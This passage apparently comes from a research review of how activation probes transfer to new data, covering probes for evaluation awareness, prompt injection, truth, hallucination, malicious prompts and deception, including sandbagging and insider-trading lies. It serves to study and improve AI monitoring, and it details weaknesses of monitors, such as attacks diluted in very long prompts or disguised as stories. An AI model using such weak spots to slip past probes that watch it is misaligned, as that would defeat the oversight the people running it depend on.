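The result resembles the two-feature model. Consistency is a signal available for any question, and the models learned to use it early in training. They later learned how well they do on particular kinds of question, which helped only with similar questions. Their predictions got worse as questions became less similar to the training data, but remained somewhat useful because the models could still rely on consistency.

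## Which differences between training and test inputs matter most?

A similarity score combines differences in topic, wording, format and task. A test question on a new subject and one in multiple-choice format can be equally far from the training data, yet a probe may work on the first and fail on the second. To separate these effects, researchers change one property of the inputs and keep the others as constant as they can.

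### Format

Datasets for evaluation awareness usually take their test prompts from benchmarks and their ordinary prompts from chats, so a prompt's purpose and its format nearly always go together. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with four sets of prompts:

- questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K (evaluation, structured)
- opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of user chats (deployment, free-form)
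- the same kind of chat messages after the model DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten them as benchmark items (deployment, structured)
- opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark about dialogues (evaluation, free-form)

One probe learned from the first two sets only, as is usual. A second learned from all four, which Devbunova calls paired training. Both used the last token's activation at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They classed these shares of each set as evaluation:

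| Prompts | Usual training | Paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat messages rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Length doesn't explain the result, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the two sets in the usual training data. Tone doesn't explain it either, because the usual probe classified about 0% of the chat messages as evaluation after DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in an academic style but left them free-form.

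The two-feature model shows why paired training should help. If each class contains equal numbers of examples in both formats, the context feature has the same mean in both classes, so the best probe gives it no weight and works equally well when that feature reverses.

The 94.5% is good evidence that the usual probe relied on layout. The 7.2% is weaker evidence that the paired probe learned the purpose of a prompt, because Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same four sets. Both deployment sets come from ShareGPT, so a probe that detected the subject matter of ShareGPT chats would also do well. A single line of dialogue from MuTual contains little to suggest a test, so the usual probe's 0% on these lines is hardly a mistake, and the paired probe's 100% may only mean that it detects MuTual. Testing the paired probe on evaluation prompts from a new source would help show whether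 it learned their purpose.

### Surface pattern

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They trained each probe on one set of harmful prompts and one set of ordinary instructions. Then they had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in the harmful prompts with harmless ones, while keeping the grammar and length the same. A good probe should classify these cleaned prompts as harmless.

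Across three models, four sets of harmful prompts and two sets of ordinary instructions, the probes classified at least 98.6% of the original test prompts correctly, but only 8.0% to 37.0% of the cleaned ones. For two of the harmful sets, GPT-4o also paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their sentence patterns, and accuracy rose to between 82.7% and 100%. Single words also mattered. The probes classified 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process", as harmful.

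A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached accuracies of 0.84 to 1.00 on the original data, mostly above 0.95. The probes could therefore have scored well by detecting wording rather than harmfulness. Wang and colleagues argue that the models themselves understand harmfulness, because when asked directly they correctly classified at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. But those were original prompts, which can also be classified accurately by counting words.

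The cleaned sets contain only harmless prompts, so accuracy on them depends heavily on the probe's threshold. A probe could classify 80% of them as harmful and still score nearly every harmful prompt above its cleaned version. The paraphrased prompts were also all harmless, so a probe that classified any paraphrase as harmless would have appeared to recover. Measuring how a probe ranks matched inputs requires testing it on both members of each pair.

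### Near-identical inputs

Kale and Vishwanath (2026) made such a comparison in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. An indirect prompt injection is text in an email, web page or file that instructs an AI agent to do something its user did not request. Developers can train a probe to detect these injections from the agent's activations just after the agent reads the text.

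Positive examples are usually moments when the agent has just read an injection, and negatives are other moments from the same conversations. Positives and negatives then also differ in position in the conversation and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a logistic regression to seven numbers describing position and length, with no access to the model. The regression reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new tasks in familiar applications.

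They then compared each injection with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also built look-alikes, in which a harmless notice has the formatting of an injection. Adding both to the training data as matched negatives gave a third probe, whose positive examples also included injected requests without the formatting. These are medians over six models, with "flagged" meaning a predicted probability above 0.5:

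| Probe | AUROC, usual test | AUROC against clean twins | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.99 | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
| Different classifier, same data | 1.00 | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| That classifier with matched negatives | 1.00 | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

The standard probe ranked injections above their twins far more often than chance, so it had learned something about injections, but it still flagged four in five twins. Accuracy on Wang and colleagues' one-class sets could not reveal this combination.

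Changing the classifier accounts for 0.05 of the 0.11 gain in AUROC, and the new data accounts for the other 0.06. Kale and Vishwanath also added each kind of new example on its own. Adding clean twins reduced the share of clean twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other positions reduced it only to 45%. Adding look-alikes reduced false alarms on look-alikes from 96% to 12%, but the probe still flagged 37% of clean twins. So each kind of negative example mostly reduces false alarms from the cue it was built to match. The probe with all the additions still flagged 49% of the harmless notices when they appeared in two other formats.

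In applications absent from training, matched negatives hardly improved the ranking of injections above their clean twins. With the same classifier, the AUROC was 0.91 without matched negatives and 0.92 with them. The share of clean twins flagged fell from 39% to 6%, but the share of unformatted injections flagged also fell, from 89% to 58%. Both groups received lower scores, so part of the drop in false alarms came from scores shifting down relative to the threshold.

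Clean twins are also an incomplete test. A text classifier that only weighted the words in the latest tool output had an AUROC of 1.00 against clean twins in new applications, even when Kale and Vishwanath trained it on the standard data, because the extra formatting was enough to distinguish the injections. For injections without that formatting, its AUROC was 0.75.

### Why a similarity analysis misses these failures

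A prompt with an injection and its clean version can share thousands of words, and in most pairs they differ only in the injected text. Their embeddings will usually be close and their word overlap high, as with a statement and its negation, because similarity scores give no extra weight to the words that determine the label.

The usual test set contains no clean twins, so the failure doesn't show up in any similarity bin. If a researcher added twins, they would probably fall into the most similar bin. If that bin held equal numbers of injections and twins, and the probe flagged every injection and 80% of the twins, its accuracy there would be 60%. A plot of accuracy against similarity might then make the probe appear to do better on less familiar inputs.

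The rewritten prompts in the other two studies pose a similar problem. A chat message in benchmark format shares its content with one class of Devbunova's training data and its layout with the other. A cleaned prompt shares most of its wording with the harmful training prompts. Neither is far from the training set as a whole, but each resembles examples with the wrong label. It may therefore help to record the labels of a test input's nearest training examples as well as their distances.

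### Register, specialty and corpus

Truth probes allow a comparison between several kinds of change. Mishra and colleagues started with 500 exam questions from MedQA, each with a correct and a wrong answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite all of them in the four styles described earlier. This varied the register, or style of language, while the medical facts stayed the same. To vary the topic, they trained probes on seven medical specialties and tested them on eight others, all in textbook style. To vary the corpus, they tested the textbook probe on two other collections of exam questions. Averaged over four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the AUROCs were:

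| Change | Familiar data | Changed data | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| New specialties | 0.784 | 0.753 | 0.031 |
| Patient style | 0.775 | 0.728 | 0.047 |
| Colloquial style | 0.775 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Clinical notes | 0.775 | 0.631 | 0.144 |
| MMLU-medical | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that the truth direction is largely robust to changes in specialty and register but not to changes in corpus. Switching to the MedMCQA corpus did cause the largest drop in performance. It is less clear that changing register matters less than switching to MMLU-medical, because the register results use the best layer for each register, chosen on the test data, while the corpus results use a single layer chosen on textbook questions. When the layer was chosen on textbook questions alone, the average drop across registers was 0.160, larger than the drop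 for MMLU-medical.

Neither question length nor layout seems to explain the probes' failure on MedMCQA. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote 100 of its short questions as longer patient cases like those in MedQA, without changing the answers. The average question grew from 14 to 58 words, but AUROC was 0.559, compared with 0.561 for the original collection. Within MMLU-medical, the probes did better on clinical knowledge (0.724), whose questions average 11 words, than on professional medicine (0.647), whose questions average 111 words and look more like MedQA's.

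When Claude rewrote the answers too, AUROC on those 100 items rose to 0.727. A reference probe trained on MedMCQA items rewritten the same way reached 0.766, though on only 20 held-out facts. With the rewriting held constant, the change of corpus therefore seems to have lowered AUROC by about 0.04 instead of 0.21. Mishra and colleagues attribute the failure, by elimination, to how the exam's writers constructed its items, most plausibly the wrong answers. The improvement after rewriting suggests that the answers' wording matters. The rewriting could have removed an unfamiliar style or left cues to wrong answers that both rewritten datasets share. Comparing against the reference probe can't show which, because that probe was also trained on rewritten answers.

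Training on all four styles at once raised AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061 on average and lowered it on textbook questions by at most 0.033. But variety was not essential, since a probe trained only on the patient style averaged 0.728 across the four styles, almost the same as the mixed probe's 0.729.

### Negation

Later studies disagree about why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones.

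*Probing the Geometry of Truth* attributes the failure to the language models rather than to the probing methods. It ran the same kind of test with four types of probe on six topics. Counting a topic as a success if AUROC exceeded 0.5, it found:

| Model | Successful topics, of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 |
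| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 |

The type of probe made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, which supports the paper's explanation. But the threshold for success was an AUROC of only 0.5, so a probe scoring 0.55 would count as a success despite being nearly useless.

The study also used only one layer per model, which was layer 12 for Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found that the general and polarity directions were about equally strong at that layer in the instruct version. Some of the apparent effect of model capability could therefore come from how fully each model had separated truth from polarity by the chosen layer. Both explanations could be true, since a model may represent truth independently of negation only in some layers, and a weaker model may not do so in any.

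The problem persisted in medical text. Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on ordinary exam questions rather than on a single affirmative template, but the probes still tended to reject correct answers containing an explicit negation.

### Task difficulty

Poulis and colleagues also varied how hard the statements were to judge, while using the same kind of facts. The simplest statements place one city in a country. Others combine two such facts, and the hardest require counting, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

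With only two cities in the list, a model can compare the two facts without counting. A probe trained on these statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, where a reference probe reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained a good deal of linearly decodable information about truth that the transferred probe did not use. Even when probes were trained and tested on the same list length, performance dropped at three cities, and longer lists made little further difference.

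Probes trained on arithmetic with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", also did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Probes trained on two operations still had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. The activations may be part of the problem here, because in one prompt format even a probe trained and tested on three operations reached only 0.59.

Yet the probe trained on one-operation arithmetic averaged 0.96 on the simple city statements, their negations and their conjunctions, at layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This transfer worked even though an equation and a sentence about Paris share no words. The transfer that failed was between the two-city and five-city examples, which can share more than half of their distinct words.

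Harder statements are also longer, so the experiment does not completely isolate difficulty. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge that length or another surface feature could contribute.

### Instructions and framing

The text around a statement can change the direction a probe learns. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements within a prompt that began "Is the following correct?" and ended "Answer:". For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. Probes trained on bare statements lost accuracy on the prompted ones, sharply at some layers.

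The question accounted for only part of the effect. When the prompt included the question but did not end with the word "Answer", the directions stayed close to those for bare statements. A meaningless sentence before the statement, with "Answer:" after it, also changed the direction, though less than a request to judge correctness did. Differently worded requests gave similar directions. Adding such a request also improved some transfers. Probes trained on two-operation arithmetic generalised weakly to simple facts without it, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 with it.

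Shortening a prompt can also hurt a probe's performance. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a minimal prompt lowered the AUROC of standard probes on the harder of the paper's prediction targets by an average of 11.1 points across six trivia datasets. Probes transferred from another language model lost much less. The paper tentatively suggests that the strongest probes for a single model use features tied to that model's prompt style.

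Noël measured the effect of framing on evaluation-awareness probes more directly. Each probe direction was the difference between mean activations for two framings of identical tasks, one announcing a test and the other suggesting ordinary use. Noël wrote six wordings of each framing and paired them in every combination, which gave 36 directions per model. The direction depended much more on the wording than on the tasks. Two directions computed from the same pair of wordings on different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs of wordings.

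Changing the wording could reverse a conclusion about model size. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between size and how well the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another, although both pairs used the same announcement of a test. Four models is a small sample, but the slopes for individual pairs were similar when Noël recomputed them on separate halves of the scoring data.

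*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that have the same task, style, length and topic, and differ only in words that suggest evaluation or deployment. This matching removes the layout cue that confounded Devbunova's first probe. But Noël's results suggest that choosing different words could still give a considerably different probe direction. Using many wordings is probably safer than adding more tasks with the same wording.

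### Which differences do the most harm?

The studies use different measures, so their results don't fit on one scale. A false-positive rate of 94.5% on rewritten prompts may partly be a threshold problem, while a drop of 0.21 in AUROC is not. Still, the evidence supports a rough order:

1. The worst failures occur when a cue that separated the classes in training becomes uninformative or changes sides, such as benchmark layout, the sentence patterns of harmful prompts, or association under negation. Probes can then misclassify most of the affected inputs.
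2. Counting and changes in how a dataset's authors wrote the answers can remove most of a probe's advantage over chance, with AUROCs of about 0.56 to 0.57.
3. Changes in register and in the surrounding prompt usually cost less, often around 0.1 in AUROC, although clinical notes and some layers fare much worse.
4. New topics cost least in the truth experiments, at about 0.03 for medical specialties.

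Which differences matter most depends as much on the training data as on the type of change. Format was decisive in Devbunova's experiment, where it separated the two classes in training. It made no measurable difference when Mishra and colleagues reformatted MedMCQA, because correct and wrong answers followed the same questions in training, so format could do little to help the probe tell them apart. A probe can also rely on topic to separate the classes. Waldis and colleagues' stance probes did much worse on new topics, possibly because some topic-specific words indicate which side an argument takes.

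Studies also disagree about how much wording matters. Haller and colleagues found truth representations brittle under changes such as typos, whereas Mishra and colleagues call theirs largely robust to much larger changes in style. Haller and colleagues retrained the probe for every altered version, while Mishra and colleagues kept one probe fixed. Haller and colleagues' scores also had much more room to drop, since they started from an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple facts, compared with 0.775 on medical questions for Mishra and colleagues.

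Counting fits the cue-based explanation less well, because nobody has identified a cue in the two-city statements that would disappear in longer lists. The probe may rely on the result of comparing two facts, a result the model cannot use to judge a list of five. One could test this by keeping the statements equally long and varying only whether the model has to count.

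## How well do probes carry over to whole new datasets?

A new dataset usually changes many properties of the inputs at once: topic, format, length, how its authors wrote the wrong answers, and how common each label is. Failures are therefore harder to explain than in experiments that vary one property at a time. But testing on a new dataset is closer to practice, where developers train a probe on the data they have and run it on whatever users type.

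### Transfer matrices and held-out datasets

To build a transfer matrix, a researcher trains one probe on each of $K$ datasets and tests every probe on all $K$. Let $A_{ij}$ be the AUROC of the probe trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$. The diagonal entries $A_{jj}$ use held-out examples from the training dataset, so a random split fills in the diagonal and nothing else. The loss from transfer is

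$$A_{jj} - A_{ij},$$

with the probe trained on $j$ acting as the reference probe.

Leave-one-dataset-out testing is more generous. For each dataset $D_j$, the researcher trains a probe on all the others together and tests it on $D_j$:

$$\mathrm{LODO}_j = A\big(f_{\mathcal{D} \setminus D_j},\, D_j\big).$$

The probe then sees as much variety as the collection offers, but no example from the source it has to handle.

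Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, give a small transfer matrix. They trained logistic regression on the activations of Llama-2-7B-chat to detect hallucinations, meaning content in an answer that the supplied documents don't support. Their main dataset, RAGTruth, covers three tasks: answering questions, turning structured data into text, and summarising. The AUROCs were:

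| Tested on | Trained on questions | Trained on data-to-text | Trained on summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.572 | 0.560 | 0.528 |
| Data-to-text | 0.514 | 0.556 | 0.511 |
| Summaries | 0.533 | 0.446 | 0.601 |

The off-diagonal entries average 0.515, so the probes barely transfer, but there was little to transfer because the diagonal entries average only 0.576. That low diagonal average is surprising, because logistic regression scored 0.795 on RAGTruth as a whole.

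### When the source gives away the label

This happened because hallucinations were much more common in one task than in the others. The reported figures imply 150 test answers per task, with hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the answers to questions and 51 of the summaries. A rule that labels every data-to-text answer a hallucination and every other answer sound would correctly label 123 of 226 hallucinations (54.4%) and 197 of 224 sound answers (87.9%). The AUROC of a yes/no rule is the average of these two shares, here 0.712. ReDeEP, a leading detector that tracks how a model uses its source documents, scored 0.733 on the same data.

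A probe can easily learn this rule, because data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe to recognise these prompts from the activations, and it reached an AUROC of 1.0. Testing on a new dataset can expose the problem, whereas a random split can't, because it puts the same mix of tasks in the training and test sets. When they moved the probes from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, logistic regression fell from 0.795 to 0.514, and four other methods scored between 0.485 and 0.552.

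Detectors of malicious prompts have a more extreme version of this problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including direct requests for harmful content, attempts to make a model ignore its safety training, and instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, so a probe can label prompts from these eleven correctly just by identifying which dataset they came from.

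In ordinary cross-validation, which repeats a random split several times, linear probes had an AUROC above 0.99 for each of four language models. With whole datasets held out, it was 0.920 for Gemma-3-27B, 0.912 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.845 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 for Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin puts the inflation at 8.0 to 16.5 points. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B was:

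| Dataset | Share of attacks | Rest of the dataset in training | Whole dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences between them mean little. Jayavibhav has the largest drop in accuracy even though half of its prompts are harmless, so the drops can't be explained only by some datasets having a single label.

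The drops were also hard to predict. On InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in tool outputs, the held-out probe caught 98.9% of attacks with Llama-3.1-8B and none with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Some of the overall decline may come from shifted scores, because the AUROC for held-out datasets pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and Fomin notes that the best threshold varies widely between probes. On datasets with only attacks, one can measure only accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the experiment can't separate shifted scores from worse ranking on those datasets.

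Fomin doesn't claim that the probes failed because they had learned to recognise datasets, since removing dataset-specific information didn't reliably improve them. A classifier could identify the source dataset from the activations 89.1% of the time. But when Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the source, average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of attacks in emails, and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing, so the directions that identify a dataset also carry some of the information about attacks. In a separate test, Fomin removed 14 features whose weights depended on particular datasets, and AUROC changed by only 0.1 points.

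### Truth across tasks

Early results on truth probes looked better. *How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) reports how well probes trained on each of 18 datasets worked on the others, using Llama-2-13b-chat. The datasets ranged from city locations to film reviews and science exams. Using eight ways of finding a direction and ten layers for each dataset gave about 1,500 probes. They were scored by "recovered accuracy", which is a probe's accuracy on a test dataset divided by that of the best probe trained on that dataset. From layer 13 onward, 36% of the probes had a recovered accuracy above 80%. The best probe averaged 92.8%, although it was trained only to classify encyclopaedia texts by category.

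Recovered accuracy makes weak probes look better than they are, because guessing alone recovers part of the best probe's accuracy. If the best probe for a two-way dataset scores 95%, guessing recovers 53% of that. A probe that recovers 80% has an accuracy of 76%, so it achieves 58% of the best probe's improvement over chance. On a hard two-way dataset where the best probe scores only 60%, guessing recovers 83%. The 92.8% is too high for guessing to explain unless most of the datasets were very hard, but the 36% is more doubtful.

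The datasets in this matrix came from three earlier papers, each with its own prompt format. Clustering the datasets by how well probes transferred between them grouped them by source paper. The formats could explain this, but so could the different kinds of question the papers used.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, reached a more negative conclusion for a related property. They had language models answer questions from seven datasets, then trained probes on the activation at the end of each answer to predict whether the answer was correct. In their main results, for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, probes transferred among three datasets of general factual questions (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), but mostly failed to transfer between these datasets and biology questions or mathematical word problems.

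Azizian and colleagues then compared the probe directions between pairs of datasets. The cosine was below 0.5 for most pairs but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, whose probes transferred well. It correlated at 0.59 with how close the transferred probe came to the reference probe, so a linear fit explains 35% of the variance.

Their title calls the directions orthogonal, but a cosine below 0.5 doesn't show that. Two random directions in this model's 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in absolute value, so even 0.3 would be a substantial overlap. They also say the low similarity causes the poor transfer, but a correlation can't establish that. Ordinary cosine is a crude measure here as well, and Mahalanobis cosine similarity tracks transfer much more closely in other data.

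A further experiment is more convincing. For each target task, Azizian and colleagues looked for the best weighted sum of the six other probe directions,

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6} \alpha_i\,\theta_i,$$

using labelled examples from the target to choose the weights $\alpha_i$. Even with this help, the combined probe did worse than one trained on the target task in the ordinary way. So the six directions together lack something that the target probe uses. This doesn't rule out a component common to all seven tasks, because a target probe could combine such a component with cues of its own.

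A more flexible classifier, a network that routes each input to one of 16 small probes, also did no better on unseen tasks than a linear probe trained on the same six tasks. One cautious method for setting thresholds kept the rate of wrong answers accepted as correct at 9% on unseen tasks, well under the limit of 30%, but it accepted only 24% of the correct answers.

### Deception

The safety organisation Apollo Research built several datasets of honest and deceptive responses and reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for probes on Llama-3.3-70B. An experiment from August 2026 used three of these datasets with five smaller models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. In one dataset the model plays characters who may lie, in another it acts as a trader who may hide insider trading, and in the third it may "sandbag", or give wrong answers on purpose.

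The average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 transfers between different datasets (six pairs for each of five models). Probes trained on roleplaying ranked sandbagging responses backwards in all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273.

The average combines five reversed transfers, with a mean of 0.21, and 25 others, with a mean of 0.52. Most transfers were close to useless on average, while roleplaying to sandbagging gave a strong signal with the wrong sign. Multiplying its scores by −1 would raise its result from 0.157 to 0.843, but knowing that the sign is wrong requires labelled sandbagging examples.

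The 70-billion-parameter model generated all the responses, and the small models only processed them as input. A 1B model may not represent that a larger model's answer is deceptive, particularly if it lacks the knowledge to answer correctly itself. Yet even with the 1B model, probes trained on sandbagging reached 0.99 to 1.00 on held-out sandbagging examples, which suggests that something in the wording or format separates the two classes.

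The reversal also depends on the set-up. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tested the same transfer on one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and got an AUROC of 0.606 instead of 0.157. They used layer 15, while the August experiment used a layer about 27.5% of the way through the model (around layer 9). In the same model, Poulis and colleagues' truth probes also reversed on negated statements in layers 4 to 10 but not in the middle layers. The choice of layer may therefore explain the difference, but the experiments may also differ in how they scaled the activations and trained the probes.

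### A probe that transferred well

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had much better results in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect "high-stakes" interactions, such as requests for urgent medical advice, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. They trained the probes on 8,000 short texts that GPT-4o wrote in four languages and various tones, lengths and styles. They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical reports, doctor–patient conversations, social media posts and prompts meant to provoke harmful answers.

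The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic texts. On the six new datasets, it averaged 0.916 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B. McKenzie and colleagues had used parts of four of these datasets while developing the probes, but not the other two. The AUROC was still 0.90 on one of those two, a set of harmful prompts called Aya Redteaming. On the other, a set of social media posts about mental health, the probes did worse than nearly all of the language-model monitors they were compared with. A classifier based on word counts did far worse than the probe across the six datasets, so the probe relies on more than vocabulary.

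Two choices probably made the task easier. GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, so the probe had to match one labeller's standard for high stakes. On a sample of the test data, human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time. McKenzie and colleagues also discarded texts that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 out of 10 for stakes, which removed most of the borderline cases that a monitor in use would have to score.

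An AUROC of 0.916 also allows many errors. At a threshold that flags 1% of low-stakes texts, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Single words could cause false positives. The probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but did not flag it when the word "emergency" was removed.

The property being probed may also explain part of the success. Whether a text is about a medical crisis is mostly clear from its content, and models probably represent such content similarly across sources. Probes for whether an answer is correct may carry over less well, because correctness depends on facts outside the text and a model may check arithmetic and biology in different ways.

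### More varied training data

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tested whether variety improves transfer. They assembled 49 datasets of correct and incorrect answers and kept eight of them, covering three kinds of task, for testing. The average accuracy of logistic regression probes on those eight datasets, using activations from Llama-2-7B-chat, was:

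| Training data | Accuracy on the eight test datasets |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% |
| The same, plus the test dataset itself | 79.1% |

The probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, scored 82.3% on its own test set. Training on 41 datasets closed 60% of the gap between that probe's transfer accuracy and the accuracy in the last row. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, since probes trained with 10 did about as well as probes trained with 800.

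Adding related datasets to the training data raised accuracy by 2 percentage points, and adding the test dataset itself raised it by almost 8. More than half of the larger increase comes from two datasets of news summaries. On one of them, accuracy rose from 65.6% to 90.2%. GPT-4-turbo wrote the false answers for most of the text-generation datasets, so a probe trained on examples from the same dataset may partly have been detecting GPT-4-turbo's style. If so, the 79.1% accuracy reached with the test dataset included overstates how well the activations reveal truth.

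Liu and colleagues see the 69.2% as support for a universal truth direction, while Azizian and colleagues take the gap that remains after training on several tasks as evidence against one. Their results are compatible. A probe trained on other tasks beats chance on a new task but does worse than one trained on that task. Fomin's probes still lost 8 to 16 points when trained on 16 datasets at a time, so training on a variety of datasets doesn't reliably close the gap.

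Simpler ways of finding the direction also transfer somewhat better. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the difference of class means scored 70.5% on new tasks, slightly more than logistic regression, which was 7 points ahead when the training data included the test dataset. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, correcting the difference of means for the training covariance improved accuracy on the training dataset but gave the worst transfer of the eight methods tested. This fits Marks and Tegmark's decision to use that correction only within a single dataset.

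A few examples from the new source can help more than any of the above. McKenzie and colleagues noticeably improved their probes with 32 labelled examples from the datasets the probes would be tested on.

### How the probe combines tokens

Some failures come from the way a probe combines the scores of many tokens. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained on short prompts because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, but some test prompts hid a request among up to a million tokens of ordinary code.

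The simplest probe scores each token and takes the mean over all $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j.$$

Suppose each of the 200 tokens in a malicious request scores 10 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 400 tokens, the mean score is 4.5, well above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

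Taking the maximum instead of the mean avoids this dilution, but it produces more false alarms as prompts get longer. If a harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of containing at least one that does. Kramár and colleagues' preferred probe is a compromise. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, with weights it has learned, and takes the highest of these averages. They compared it with several alternatives:

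| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, maximum of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Learned weights over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Preferred probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Learned weights, long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |

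The preferred probe, trained only on short prompts, handles long prompts nearly as well as the one trained on them. The mean probe's failure on long prompts therefore can't be due to Gemini representing attacks differently in them. The same change did little to help detect attacks that another model had disguised by rewriting the request as part of a story. The probe that uses the maximum of a moving average caught most of those, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

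Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable architecture and varied training data to transfer broadly. Google has used their findings in probes that now monitor Gemini for misuse.

### Choosing components of the activations

Yoo and Skapars instead varied which parts of the activations the probe could use. They trained on the roleplaying dataset and tested on three other Apollo datasets. They computed the principal components of the training activations, which are directions at right angles to one another, ordered from most to least by how much the activations vary along them. They then trained probes on different subsets of the first 100 components.

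To find out how well any subset could do, they started with none and repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples. The probe's weights still came only from the roleplaying data, and the final score came from target examples that the search had not used. Then they tried to choose components without target data. For each one, a language model read the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how likely it was to carry over to other situations. The probe used the 19 components that got the top rating given, a 6, in two separate runs. The AUROCs for the two harder datasets were:

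| Components used | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 chosen by the language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| First 100, probe trained on the target | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The third row shows that roleplaying data can yield a direction that works almost as well as one trained on the target dataset. But the search picked a separate subset of components for each target, and only five components appeared in more than one subset. With 100 components to choose from, the search may have found a combination that suits one dataset without isolating a general representation of deception.

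The useful components were not simply those that separate honest from deceptive responses in the target data. When Yoo and Skapars chose the components that a target-trained probe weighted most, then fitted the weights on roleplaying, the AUROC for sandbagging fell below 0.5. A component can be informative in both datasets even if a high value indicates deception in one and honesty in the other.

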